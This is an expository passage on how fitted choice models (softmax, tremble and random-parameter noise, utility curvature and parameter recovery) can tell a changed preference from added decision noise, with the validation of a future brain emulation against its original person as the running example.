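# Telling changed preferences from decision noise in fitted choice models, with application to brain emulations

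## Two explanations for the same change in choices

A brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain. Its makers would scan the brain, work out how its cells connect and behave, and run the resulting model on a computer, hoping that it acts as the person did. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. If somebody does, an obvious check will be to give the emulation the same choices the person faced before the scan and compare its answers with the person's recorded answers, which serve as the baseline.

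Suppose the person usually gave up a little money to help a stranger, and the emulation does so less often. The emulation may care less about strangers, or it may care exactly as much but choose less reliably, as a tired or drunk person does. Economists and psychologists use fitted choice models to separate these explanations. Such a model splits a record of choices into numbers for what the chooser wants and a number for how closely the choices follow from those wants. The split is easy to compute, but it can go wrong in several ways, some of them hard to notice.

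### What an emulation is, and how far the work has got

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model a simulation if it matches a brain's outputs by any means, and an emulation only if it does so by running the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may catch the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there is none. The distinction matters when comparing choices, because a model tuned on the baseline answers would reproduce them because of that tuning, not because it ran the brain's causal processes.

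Work on emulating human brains is at the proof-of-concept stage. The largest piece of human brain mapped finely enough to show individual synapses, the junctions between neurons, measures about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Zanichelli and colleagues count only 104 fully checked neurons in it, out of a brain's 86 billion. Computing power is less of an obstacle than data. Schons reports in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that researchers have run a basic model of human scale on about 14,000 graphics processors, at a 120th of real speed. But no brain model of any species is yet fully accurate biologically. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Stanford University announced a "digital twin" of the human brain, an AI model to be trained on some 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people. Scanners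 of that kind cannot pick out single neurons, and a model trained on the combined data would not emulate any particular person's brain.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a virtual fruit fly that walked, groomed and fed under the direction of a model of a fly's brain. Many people took it for the first "uploaded" animal. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* attributed the movements to routines already programmed into the virtual body. Eon's own *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) acknowledged that staff had chosen the links from brain to body by hand and that learning and internal state were largely missing.

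The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that even a complete wiring diagram gives the number of connections between two neurons but omits their exact strength, their delay and the electrical properties of the cells. Modellers have to fill in these details themselves. The simplest fly simulations give every neuron the same properties and scale every connection by a single constant, which the modellers found by trial and error. Such guesses are one reason to expect that a first human emulation would differ from its original in some way.

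There is no human emulation to test, so the evidence on how to tell the two explanations apart comes from simulated choosers, whose preferences and reliability the researcher sets in advance, and from people who were distracted, intoxicated, impaired or brain-injured when they chose. Any conclusion about emulations is an inference from this evidence.

### Fidelity as a match between profiles

In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) of the Carboncopies Foundation make the fullest proposal for testing an emulation against its original. They assume that emulation will work and ask how its makers should settle the many compromises involved. For instance, a simulation advances in small time steps. Halving the step roughly doubles the computation, but too large a step makes neurons fire together when real ones would not. Software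 that traces neurons through a scan can also miss synapses, which probably hold memories, so enough misses could give the emulated person amnesia. Several such shortcuts together may do considerable harm even if each does little alone.

They propose giving the original person and the emulation the same broad battery of tests, covering memory, planning, language, motor skill, social understanding and helpfulness to others. Fidelity is the degree to which the two profiles of scores match. A high score has no merit in itself, so an emulation of a dyslexic person should also be dyslexic.

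Applied to choices, that rule means that an emulation of somebody who chose erratically before the scan should choose just as erratically. An emulation that followed the person's preferences more strictly than the person did would be faulty by this standard, even though it would look like an improvement.

Linssen and Koene leave open how closely an emulation must match the person. They say it is unclear which scores are adequate, which tests are indispensable and which are redundant, and that no standard set of tests exists. They do ask for reliability checks, such as splitting a test in half and comparing the halves. This suggests that a difference between the person's and the emulation's scores means little if it is no larger than the difference between the person's own scores on the two halves, though Linssen and Koene set no such threshold.

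They also regard even a comprehensive battery as necessary but not sufficient. The Carboncopies Foundation went further in its reply to the fly demonstration, arguing that behaviour alone cannot distinguish an emulation from a lookup table, so validation must also examine the activity of the circuits inside. This is a good reason not to certify an emulation on its choices alone, but the choices are still needed. Researchers cannot yet generally work out what the firing of neurons means, so they could not tell from a discrepancy in some circuit whether the emulated person had become less generous. Circuit activity is also ambiguous, since different settings of neurons and synapses can produce much the same overall activity. The behavioural version of that ambiguity can be written as a single formula.

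### One offer, two numbers

Suppose a person can give up c = 4 units of money so that a stranger gains b units. The analyst describes the choice with a utility function, which assigns each option a number for how much the person wants it. Keeping the money has utility 0, and giving it has utility wb − c, where w is the weight the person puts on the stranger's gain.

The preference parameter w is how much a unit in the stranger's hands is worth to the chooser, relative to a unit in the chooser's own. At w = 0.5 it is worth half as much, so the chooser prefers to give when b is above 8 and prefers not to when b is below 8. The indifference point, where the two options are equally good, is b = 8 in this case and b = c/w in general.

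Real people do not switch cleanly from never giving to always giving at b = 8. They sometimes refuse a good offer and sometimes accept a poor one. Decision noise is the name for this variation, the part of the choices that the fitted utility function does not explain. The softmax rule, also called the logit rule, is a common way to describe it. It turns the difference in utility into a probability:

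P(give) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ(wb − c)))

Here θ, the inverse temperature, sets how closely choices follow utility. At θ = 0, the chooser picks either option with equal probability, whatever the offer. As θ grows, the choice probability approaches a step function that switches at the indifference point. Noise in this sense is whatever affects choices but isn't in the formula, including slips of the finger, lapses of attention, and considerations that moved the chooser but that the analyst omitted.

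The baseline person has w = 0.5 and θ = 1. The table lists the chance of giving at three offers for that person and for three possible emulations.

| Chooser | w | θ | b = 4 | b = 8 | b = 12 | Indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline person | 0.5 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 8 |
| Noisier emulation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 8 |
| Much less generous emulation | 1/3 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 12 |
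| Slightly less generous emulation | 0.417 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 9.6 |

Halving θ moves every probability towards one half. The indifference point stays at b = 8, so the noisier emulation gives less often than the person above that point and more often below it. At b = 4, it gives 27 times in 100, compared with the person's 12. Lowering w to 1/3 instead reduces giving at every offer and moves the indifference point from 8 to 12.

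The two faults therefore affect choices differently across a range of offers, but they can produce the same result at a single offer. Suppose the makers ask only about b = 12, and the emulation gives 73 times in 100 where the person gave 88. Two emulations in the table give at this rate. The one in the second row cares about strangers as much as the person did but chooses less reliably, while the one in the last row chooses as reliably as the person did but cares somewhat less.

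More answers to the same question would not determine both w and θ. A probability of 0.73 means that θ(wb − c) equals 1, and with b = 12 and c = 4 this becomes θ(12w − 4) = 1. This equation has two unknowns, so a whole curve of pairs satisfies it. An emulation with w = 0.375 and θ = 2 is on the curve, and is less generous and more consistent than the person. An emulation with w = 1 and θ = 0.125 is also on the curve, but it values the stranger's gain as highly as its own money and chooses almost at random. A thousand more answers at b = 12 would locate the curve more precisely, but not the emulation's position on it.

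In principle, a second offer can distinguish the two explanations. At b = 8, the noisier emulation gives half the time and the slightly less generous one about a third of the time. Two exact probabilities determine both w and θ if the cost is known and the formula is correct. In practice, the analyst sees a limited number of yes-or-no choices and can't be sure the formula is correct. Other evidence can then help, such as how long each choice takes or whether the choices as a whole obey the consistency axioms that any stable utility function implies.

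### What depends on the answer

The two faults would lead the makers to look for different causes. No one has traced a fault of choice in an emulation to its cause, so what follows is inference. Excess noise would lead them to check first how the model is run, such as the size of the time step or the number of bits that store each value. These are easy to investigate, because the makers can rerun the same brain with other settings and compare. A shifted w points more towards what the model contains, such as connections that the tracing software missed or signalling chemicals that the modellers left out, and repairing it could mean going back to the scan. The division is rough, because a fault in brain chemistry could plausibly change both w and the noise.

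A wrong diagnosis can also make matters worse. Suppose the emulation has w = 1/3, and its makers mistake the drop in giving for noise and double θ. The emulation will then act more consistently on the wrong preference. At b = 8, where the person gave half the time, its chance of giving falls from 0.21 to 0.06.

The explanation also affects how far anyone should rely on the emulation in the meantime, for example to decide on the person's behalf how to spend their money. The effect of noise can be reduced by asking several times and taking the majority answer, provided the errors are independent of one another. At b = 10 the baseline person gives with probability 0.73. The noisier emulation gives with probability 0.62 when asked once and about 0.80 by majority over eleven answers. The emulation with w = 1/3 gives with probability 0.34 when asked once and only 0.13 by majority, so repetition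 takes it further from what the person wanted. There may be legal consequences as well, since Linssen and Koene want clear liability for defects that arise in the upload, and a changed motive is presumably a more serious defect than an unsteady one.

A changed w would still not prove that the copying had failed. Linssen and Koene expect that leaving a biological body behind could itself shift a person's needs, desires and goals, and they suggest testing directly after the upload to keep that influence small. In the giving example, an emulation with no food or rent to pay for might value its own money half as much as before, while its concern for the stranger and its θ stay the same. Giving would then be worth 0.5b − 2. An analyst who fits the old formula, with the weight on the chooser's own cost still fixed at one, will get w = 1 and θ = 0.5. The emulation would appear twice as generous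 and its choices twice as noisy, although the only change is that it needs less money.

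## Choosing where noise enters the model

The emulation that needs less money looked noisier only because the analyst had fixed the weight on its own money at one. The analyst makes a similar decision about where noise enters the model. Softmax adds it to the difference in utility between the options. The analyst could instead add it to the act of choosing or to the preference parameter itself, and the same choices may then support a different account of what changed.

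### Three places for the noise

In a Fechner model, the chooser misjudges the difference in utility between the two options by a new random amount each time. Mistakes are therefore common when the options are close in utility and become rare as the gap widens. In the giving example, the person gives if wb − c + e is above zero, where e is the error. If e follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one, the probability of giving follows the softmax formula. A normal distribution leads to the probit formula, which behaves almost identically. Economists usually derive both formulas from a random utility model, which adds a separate random error to the utility of each option.

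A tremble model assumes that the chooser knows which option is better but picks the other one with a constant probability κ, as if the hand had slipped:

P(give) = 1 − κ if wb > c, and κ if wb < c

Slips are as likely on easy questions as on hard ones. Some analysts assume instead that the chooser occasionally guesses, picking one of the two options at random. Half of these guesses are right, so guessing at a rate of 2κ produces mistakes at a rate of κ.

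In a random-parameter model, the chooser makes no mistakes at all, but the preference varies from one choice to the next. The weight on the stranger's gain is w on average and w + e at the moment of choosing, and the person gives whenever w + e is above c/b. With a logistic e, the formula is:

P(give) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(w − c/b)))

A high λ means that the weight varies little. The softmax exponent θ(wb − c) equals θb(w − c/b), which is the random-parameter exponent with θb in place of λ. When b is the same for every offer and only the cost varies, the two models therefore make identical predictions, and collecting more choices cannot help distinguish them.

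They differ once b varies. The table shows the chance of giving for a person with w = 0.5. The softmax column uses θ = 1, as before, and the tremble column uses κ = 0.12. The last column uses λ = 8, which makes the random-parameter curve as steep as the softmax one at the indifference point b = 8.

| Offer | Softmax | Tremble | Random parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give 4, stranger gains 4 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
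| Give 4, stranger gains 12 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Give 8, stranger gains 24 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Give 4, stranger gains 0 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Give 1, stranger gains 0 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0 |

The third offer doubles both amounts in the second. Under softmax, this makes the person more reliable because the difference in utility also doubles. Under the other two models, the person's reliability doesn't change because the ratio of cost to benefit is the same.

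In the last two offers the money disappears. Giving is then a dominated option, meaning one that is worse in some respect and better in none. No value of w can make it attractive, so a random-parameter model gives it a probability of exactly zero. But people sometimes choose dominated options, and a single such choice in the record would rule out the pure random-parameter model whatever its parameters. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015; a working paper that became a journal article in 2018) therefore adds a tremble to the model. Softmax allows dominated choices, but it predicts that a person will throw away one unit of money 27 times in 100, which seems far too often for such an easy question. The formula takes into account only how small the stakes are, not how easy the question is. The analyst can add a tremble to softmax too, and then fit θ to the hard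 questions without having to make it explain every slip on the easy ones.

### What choices cannot reveal about scale

Suppose now that the stranger's gain has weight p and that the chooser's own money has weight q instead of a fixed weight of one. The utility of giving is pb − qc, and under softmax the choice probability depends on

θ(pb − qc) = (θp)b − (θq)c

Choices at different offers can identify the products θp and θq, but not θ, p and q separately. Their ratio is p/q, because θ cancels out, and this is the w of the original formula. We can therefore still detect a shift in how much the person values a stranger's money relative to their own.

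Choices alone don't determine the overall scale of the preference weights. The baseline person has p = 0.5, q = 1 and θ = 1, so the products θp and θq are 0.5 and 1. If the emulation's choices give 0.25 and 0.5, it may have the same weights as the person but choose with half the precision, or it may choose with the same precision but care half as much about both the stranger and its own money. Both descriptions predict the same probability for every possible offer, so choices can't distinguish a uniform loss of caring, as one might expect in apathy or depression, from an increase in noise.

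The usual remedy is normalization, which means fixing one of the three numbers by convention. Setting q = 1 expresses everything in units of the chooser's own money, which gives the fit a single solution and makes w comparable between two fits. But the number reported as θ is then θq, the precision of choice multiplied by the importance of money, and a fall in either one will lower it. An analyst could instead set θ = 1 and leave both weights free. The same emulation would then appear to care half as much about each of its concerns while choosing as precisely as before. Both conventions fit the data equally well, so a report that "noise doubled" or "caring halved" partly reflects the choice of convention.

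Changing the noise model does not solve this problem. In the tremble and random-parameter models, only the ranking of the two options matters, and halving both weights leaves every ranking unchanged. A uniform loss of caring would therefore have no effect on choices. An analyst using these models would attribute any drop in consistency to something else, but only because the models rule out apathy as a cause by assumption.

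Apathy may also produce real noise. Chavez, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Relating Cognitive Skills and Personality Traits to Economic Preferences*, describe a chooser who can judge the options more precisely by making an effort, and who guesses when the effort isn't worth making. Someone who cares less about every outcome has less reason to make the effort. On this account, an emulation could choose erratically because its motives had weakened, even if its ability to think was intact. Choices alone would not distinguish weakened motives from impaired thinking, but a test that gave the emulation no reason to hold back effort might.

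### Curved utility changes the meaning of θ

In the giving example, utility rises in a straight line with money. To describe attitudes to risk, economists usually let it curve, and one common form is u(x) = x^α. When α is below 1, each extra unit of money adds less utility than the last, so the person prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff, while a person with α above 1 prefers the gamble. Setting the weight on money to one no longer fixes the scale of utility, because α also changes the size of utility differences.

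Olschewski, Sirotkin and Rieskamp (2022), in *Empirical underidentification in estimating random utility models*, give an example with a gamble that pays 80 or 20 with equal chances. A cautious chooser with α = 0.8 finds the gamble as good as a sure amount of about 48. For a risk-seeking chooser with α = 1.2, that amount is about 52. Each then chooses between the gamble and a sure amount two units lower, so the gamble is better by two units for both. With θ = 1, the cautious chooser takes the gamble 68% of the time and the risk-seeking chooser takes it 99% of the time. The risk-seeking chooser's θ would have to fall to 0.15 to bring their rate down to 68%. Olschewski and colleagues conclude that analysts cannot use θ to compare consistency between people with different attitudes to risk.

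The same must apply to a person and an emulation whose attitudes to risk differ. If the person had α = 0.8 and the emulation has α = 1.2, and both judge such gambles equally well in money terms, the fitted θ will drop by 85%. The makers would infer a changed attitude to risk and a severe loss of precision, when only the attitude to risk had changed. If α had fallen instead, the emulation would seem to think much more clearly than the person did.

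Nathaniel Wilcox proposed a correction in 2011, known as contextual utility. As Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, set it out, the analyst divides the difference in expected utility by the range of utilities at stake in that pair of options:

P(choose X) = F( θ · (EU(X) − EU(Y)) / (u(z_max) − u(z_min)) )

Here EU is expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities, and F is the logistic or normal curve. The largest and smallest payoffs across the two options are z_max and z_min, which are 80 and 20 in the example. For the cautious chooser, the utility difference is 0.754 and the utility range is 22.3, a ratio of 0.034. For the risk-seeking chooser, the difference is 4.96 and the range is 155.8, a ratio of 0.032. A single θ of 22.3 now predicts 68% for the cautious chooser and 67% for the risk-seeking one.

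Other corrections rescale the utilities across the whole set of questions, rescale the payoffs before applying the curve, or divide by the variability of the options. Another converts each gamble into its equivalent in sure money before adding the noise. In simulations with 60 choices each, Olschewski and colleagues found that uncorrected estimates of α and θ were strongly correlated, at about −0.7, so an error in one caused an error in the other. Rescaling utilities across the question set brought the correlation close to zero. Even for the question set that had worked best without correction, the average error in θ fell from 76% of its true value to under 30%, though the estimates of α became slightly less accurate.

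Rescaling by the options on offer also makes θ depend on which questions the analyst asked. This matters little in a before-and-after comparison if the emulation answers the same questions the person did. Correcting for curvature also doesn't remove the limit on scale. Halving all utilities halves both the numerator and denominator of Wilcox's ratio, so the ratio doesn't change if the emulation cares uniformly less about everything.

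### When a more cautious chooser seems to gamble more

Curvature can also make a standard model predict that more risk-averse people will gamble more often. Apesteguia and Ballester consider a choice between a sure $5 and a gamble that pays $60 with a 10% chance and $1 otherwise. They use the utility function u(m) = m^(1−r)/(1−r), where r is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. At r = 1 the function becomes the logarithm of m. People with r below about 0.19 prefer the gamble, and those above it prefer the $5. The chance of gambling should keep falling as r rises, but under softmax it falls only until r reaches about 0.75 and then rises.

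The next table shows the case under three noise models. The first is softmax on expected utility with θ = 1, the second is softmax on the gamble's sure-money value with θ = 1 per dollar, and the third is a random-parameter model with λ = 2.5.

| Risk aversion r | Noise on utility | Noise on money value | Random parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
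| 1.15 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.02 | below 0.01 |

In the first column, someone with r = 3 gambles almost twice as often as someone with r = 0.75, because the utilities of all amounts above $1 get closer together as r grows. At r = 3, $5 has a utility of −0.02 and $1 a utility of −0.5, so even a strong preference for the sure money amounts to a small difference in utility, which noise of a fixed size outweighs. The column also gives the same probability for r = 0.5 and r = 1.15, so an analyst who saw only this question could not tell a mildly cautious chooser from a much more cautious one, even if θ were known.

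Apesteguia and Ballester prove that this reversal happens, at some level of risk aversion, for every pair of gambles in which one is safer and neither dominates. It affects all models that add independent errors of a fixed size to this kind of utility, or to the other standard kind, in which aversion to a gamble does not depend on wealth. A random-parameter model avoids the reversal because raising r increases the share of moments at which the safer option is better.

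They then fitted both models to choices that 253 Danish adults had made between pairs of gambles. For the whole sample, the estimate of r was 0.66 under the standard model and 0.75 under the random-parameter model. For the most cautious fifth, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. The standard model's precision parameter rose from 0.275 for the whole sample to 128.8 for the most cautious fifth, while the random-parameter model's rose only from 2.5 to 2.7. The most cautious fifth are unlikely to choose hundreds of times more precisely than the sample as a whole, so most of the rise in the standard model presumably reflects the shrinking scale of their utilities.

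Holding the noise constant makes the standard model's estimates worse. When Apesteguia and Ballester kept the model's precision at its value for the whole sample, its estimate for the most cautious fifth fell from 1.46 to 0.71. Similarly, an analyst who kept θ at the person's baseline value to isolate any change in an emulation's preferences would miss most of the change if the emulation had become much more cautious.

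Keffert and Schweizer accept the criticism of the standard model but think the demand behind it goes too far. Suppose two gambles have the same worst outcome, but one has more risk among its good outcomes. An extremely cautious person looks almost only at the worst outcome and is nearly indifferent between them, while a moderately cautious person more clearly prefers the less risky one. There is then good reason for the chance of choosing the less risky gamble to fall as caution becomes extreme. This reply does not justify the standard model's behavior in the $5 example, where the safe option involves no risk and a more cautious person should prefer it more strongly.

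They show that adding noise to money values, as in the second column, always works when one option is a sure amount but can fail when both are risky. Under the utility function used here, it produced reversals for 36 of the 40 pairs in the Danish experiment, and the other four were choices between two sure amounts. Their own model adds noise to the sum of money that would make the worse gamble as good as the better one. Its estimates of risk aversion were fairly similar to those of the random-parameter model. The standard model's estimates were mostly similar too, once each person had a separate noise level.

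### Separating unstable preferences from mistakes

A model can contain more than one kind of noise if the record of choices is long enough. *Are Economists’ Preferences Psychologists’ Personality Traits?* (Jagelka, 2023) uses 103 choices from each of 1,224 Canadian students in their last year of high school. Of these choices, 55 were between two lotteries and 48 were between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. The model has five parameters for each student: risk aversion, the discount rate (how steeply the value of a payment falls with delay), the instability of each of those two, and a rate of mistakes.

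For a lottery question, let r* be the level of risk aversion at which the two lotteries are equally good. The student's own risk aversion is r on average and varies from choice to choice with standard deviation s. The chance of preferring the riskier lottery is

P = Φ((r* − r)/s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The student then picks the less preferred lottery with probability κ, so the chance of actually choosing the riskier one is (1 − κ)P + κ(1 − P). The delay questions work in the same way, with a threshold discount rate in place of r*. That threshold depends on the student's risk aversion, because curved utility makes the larger payment less of an improvement.

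The two sources of error produce different patterns of choices. For a student with r = 0.66, s = 0.15 and κ = 0.06, drift in r alone makes the student prefer the safer lottery 16% of the time at a question with r* = 0.81. At r* = 1.26, drift almost never changes the preference, and nearly all safe choices are slips. Only slips explain choosing a dominated option. For example, each set of questions in one common format ended with a choice between two certain payments, and no level of risk aversion explains choosing the smaller.

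Jagelka checked that the model needed both unstable preferences and slips by simulating a typical student's choices. In each list of questions, one option became steadily more attractive, so a consistent chooser should switch to it once, at a predictable point. The real students switched at inconsistent points on comparable lists 1,031 times and switched back within a list 2,779 times. With unstable preferences but no slips, the simulation produced 1,025 inconsistent switching points, close to the real count, but only 198 switches back. Tripling the instability raised the switches back to 2,628 but also raised the inconsistent switching points to 1,657. Unstable preferences could therefore explain the small inconsistencies between lists, but slips were needed to explain the larger ones, the switches back, without producing too many small ones.

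The average student had a risk aversion of about 1 and a discount rate of 23%, and picked the less preferred option 6% of the time. Jagelka related the five parameters to school grades, a numeracy test and survey answers about personality. Cognitive ability was the main correlate of mistakes. Students one standard deviation higher in ability had a mistake rate about one percentage point lower, though ability accounted for only about 15% of the variation in that rate. Conscientiousness was associated with patience and stable preferences, and explained about a third of the variation in discount rates. Extraverted students were less patient and more willing to take risks. In the full model, abler students were slightly more risk-averse, although simple correlations had suggested the opposite.

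These results suggest that what people want and how reliably they choose it can vary separately, but the finding depends partly on the noise model. Chavez and colleagues fitted the choices of 2,204 Chinese fifth-graders with noise on utility differences plus guessing, and allowed each child's errors to be correlated across questions. They found that personality and cognitive skill had only weak effects on preferences but strong effects on noise and guessing. They also dispute the reason for abandoning utility noise, because a whole list of questions can single out one value of r even when a reversal on one question leaves two possible. The children were much younger than Jagelka's students and faced different tasks, so the disagreement may not come from the noise models alone.

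Their estimates of risk aversion also depended on modelling choices, although the children's answers were the same throughout. In the simplest model, girls appeared 12% more risk-averse than boys. The gap disappeared when the model included guessing, correlated errors and psychological traits. When it also had a more flexible utility function, boys appeared 29% more risk-averse than girls. A comparison between a person and an emulation could presumably change sign in the same way.

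### What speaks for each model in a before-and-after comparison

Softmax with a small tremble best suits choices like the giving example, where utility is linear and the main interest is a ratio of weights. It needs few parameters, it allows more errors on hard questions than on easy ones, and w is comparable between the two fits. The fitted θ is comparable only if we assume that the emulation cares as much about money as the person did.

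Plain softmax on expected utility is a poor choice for risky decisions, because any change in curvature also affects θ. Noise on money values is easy to interpret and works well if every question compares a gamble with a sure amount. Wilcox's version suits pairs of simple gambles, but it does not remove every reversal. Apesteguia and Ballester show that it can fail when the gambles involve more than three possible outcomes.

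A random-parameter model with a tremble is the most dependable way to measure a large shift in risk aversion, and its noise parameter, s, stays on the same scale when the preference moves. The model treats this noise as movement in the preference itself, but Jagelka acknowledges that it may equally reflect imperfect self-knowledge or measurement error, so an emulation with a larger s than the original person does not necessarily have less settled motives.

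The tremble is worth including in any of these models, because a brief failure in the simulation could plausibly cause an occasional lapse on any question. But a fault in the simulation may not match any term in the model. Keffert and Schweizer see little reason to expect one noise model to be best everywhere, since people make different mistakes in different situations.

The amount of data also limits the choice of noise model. When Jagelka fitted the model to each student separately, average risk aversion alone explained almost 90% of the differences in how many safe options students chose. The estimates of instability and mistakes were much less certain because most students made few inconsistent choices, and the fuller model had to pool information across all 1,224 students. An emulation can be compared with only one person. About a hundred of that person's choices could be enough to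 detect a large change in preferences, but would probably be too few to show whether inconsistent choices came from mistakes or from unstable preferences.

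## Choosing the questions and checking parameter recovery

If only about a hundred of the person's choices are on record, the fitted results depend heavily on which questions the makers asked. Some sets of questions make an unreliable chooser look cautious or generous. With others, no fitting method can separate preference from noise. Analysts can find both faults before collecting any data by working out how choosers with known parameters would answer.

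### How slips pass for preferences

Lists like Jagelka's, in which one option improves from row to row, are called multiple price lists and are often used to measure attitudes to risk. When the riskier option improves, a more cautious person switches to it later and so makes more safe choices.

Slips change this count even when the attitude to risk stays the same. *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability* (Andersson, Tyran and colleagues, working paper 2013, journal article 2016) used two ten-row lists of choices between 50-50 gambles. On the first list, the safer gamble paid 30 or 50 Danish crowns, and the riskier one paid 5 or a prize that rose from 60 in the first row to 220 in the last. On the second list, the safer gamble paid 25 or 45, and the riskier gamble's top prize reached only 75 by the seventh row, then jumped to 95, 135 and 215 in the last three.

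A person with risk aversion r = 0.3 who never slips makes three safe choices on the first list and seven on the second. Now suppose the person picks the less preferred gamble 10% of the time. On the first list, a slip removes a safe choice in three rows and adds one in the other seven, so the expected number of safe choices is 3 × 0.9 + 7 × 0.1 = 3.4. On the second list, the expected number is 7 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.1 = 6.6. The same rate of slips therefore makes the person look more cautious on the first list and less cautious on the second.

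| Chooser | Safe choices, first list | Safe choices, second list |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.3, no slips | 3 | 7 |
| r = 0.3, 10% slips | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| r = 0.3, 30% slips | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| r = 0.6, no slips | 6 | 8 |

Slips pull both counts towards five, whereas greater caution raises both. If an emulation took only the first list, either slips or greater caution could make it look more cautious than the person, and the second list would help to show which was responsible.

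Andersson and colleagues invited a random sample of Danish adults to take part online. A total of 2,334 people completed the first list in 2008, and 1,415 of them completed the second about a year later. Participants also had ten minutes to solve 20 pattern puzzles, a standard test of reasoning. The researchers dropped people who rushed or chose the same side in every row. Among the rest, higher scorers made fewer safe choices on the first list (a correlation of −0.085 among 1,611 people) and more on the second (+0.129 among 1,040). The signs were also opposite among the 793 people who remained in both samples. Greater reasoning ability can't make the same people both more and less willing to take risks, but it could produce this pattern by reducing their mistakes. The effects were small, at about 0.2 safe choices per standard deviation of test score.

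The researchers then fitted one model to both lists. When they assumed the same amount of noise for everyone, estimated risk aversion fell by 0.010 for every puzzle solved. When they let noise vary with ability, the drop shrank to 0.004, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and abler people's choices were clearly less noisy.

Andersson, Holm and colleagues repeated the analysis in *Robust Inference in Risk Elicitation Tasks* (a 2018 working paper, published in a journal in 2020), using a random-parameter model with a tremble and the 1,396 people who had completed both lists. Letting noise vary between people reduced the fall in risk aversion per extra puzzle solved by only about a quarter, from 0.0088 to 0.0065, and the first figure was itself barely distinguishable from zero. Each extra puzzle solved was also associated with a slip rate 0.9 percentage points lower. The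 evidence that ability goes with fewer slips is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is unrelated to risk aversion. The personality traits agreeableness and openness to experience were associated with greater risk aversion, and these links hardly changed when noise could vary.

The same study shows that a better noise model does little to correct for a one-sided list. On the first list alone, risk aversion fell by 0.0148 per puzzle with common noise and by 0.0130 when noise could vary, both clearly different from zero. The apparent link with ability weakened only when the second list was added. The slip rates also suggest that 10% is not an extreme assumption. With one rate for everybody, the estimates were 16% on the first list and 30% on the second, though they may partly reflect differences in attitude between people that the model did not capture.

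Other studies had disagreed about the direction of the link between ability and risk aversion. Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, combined 62 estimates from 30 studies and found no credible association. They explain the conflicting results by how random answers would score on each task. One widely used list has 20 rows, each offering a 50% chance of $300 or a sure amount that rises from $0 to $190 in steps of $10. A person indifferent to risk takes the gamble in about 15 rows. A person who flips a coin takes it in about ten. So does a careful chooser with r of about 0.4, an ordinary level of risk aversion, so the count alone can't distinguish the two.

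Lilleholt (2019), in *Cognitive ability and risk aversion*, pooled 97 studies of gambles over gains, with 90,723 participants, and found that people with higher cognitive ability were slightly less risk-averse. If most of those studies used choice lists on which random answers look risk-averse, this result could arise solely because people with lower ability make more errors. A small real link between ability and risk aversion is also possible.

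The same thing can happen with generosity. If the makers offer ten trades and the person would refuse eight of them, an emulation that makes more random errors than the person will give more often and seem kinder. If the person would accept eight, those errors will make the emulation give less often and seem meaner.

### How a recovery test works

Parameter recovery tests whether a set of questions can separate w from θ. The analyst picks true values, say w = 0.5 and θ = 1, and computes the probability of giving at each offer in the planned set. The analyst then simulates the answers of a person with those parameters by making a random draw for each offer, and fits the model to those answers as if the true values were unknown. The fit usually uses maximum likelihood, which looks for the parameters that make the answers most probable. The analyst repeats this thousands of times with new random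 draws and compares the estimates with the true values.

The bias is the average estimate minus the true value. An unbiased method can still be useless for a single person, because large errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average. The analyst therefore also computes the average absolute error, which ignores direction. The third measure is the correlation between the estimates of the two parameters. When it is strong, the fit tends to compensate for an error in one parameter with an error in the other. The analyst then repeats the exercise with other true values, because questions that recover one chooser's parameters well may recover another's poorly.

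*On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues, 2026) describes a convenient setup in which one program presents the task to real participants, simulates artificial ones, and computes the probability of any recorded answer. The simulated participants then face exactly the same task as the real ones. The program could also give an emulation the same questions the person got.

The giving example shows how much the choice of questions matters. Suppose the makers can ask 60 questions, all with a cost of 4, and are comparing two plans that each use five offers 12 times. The table gives the standard error of each estimate, which is roughly its typical distance from the true value, calculated from the usual large-sample formula with w = 0.5 and θ = 1.

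| Offers | Error in w | Error in θ | Correlation of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 | 0.04 | 0.27 | −0.29 |
| b = 12, 14, 16, 18, 20 | 0.26 | 1.26 | −0.98 |

The first plan has offers on both sides of the indifference point at b = 8 and measures w to within about 8%. The second has the same number of questions, but all its offers are above that point, where the person nearly always gives. A more generous but less consistent person would answer almost identically, so the fit can't distinguish the two, and the error in w is nearly seven times as large.

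### What 60 choices can recover

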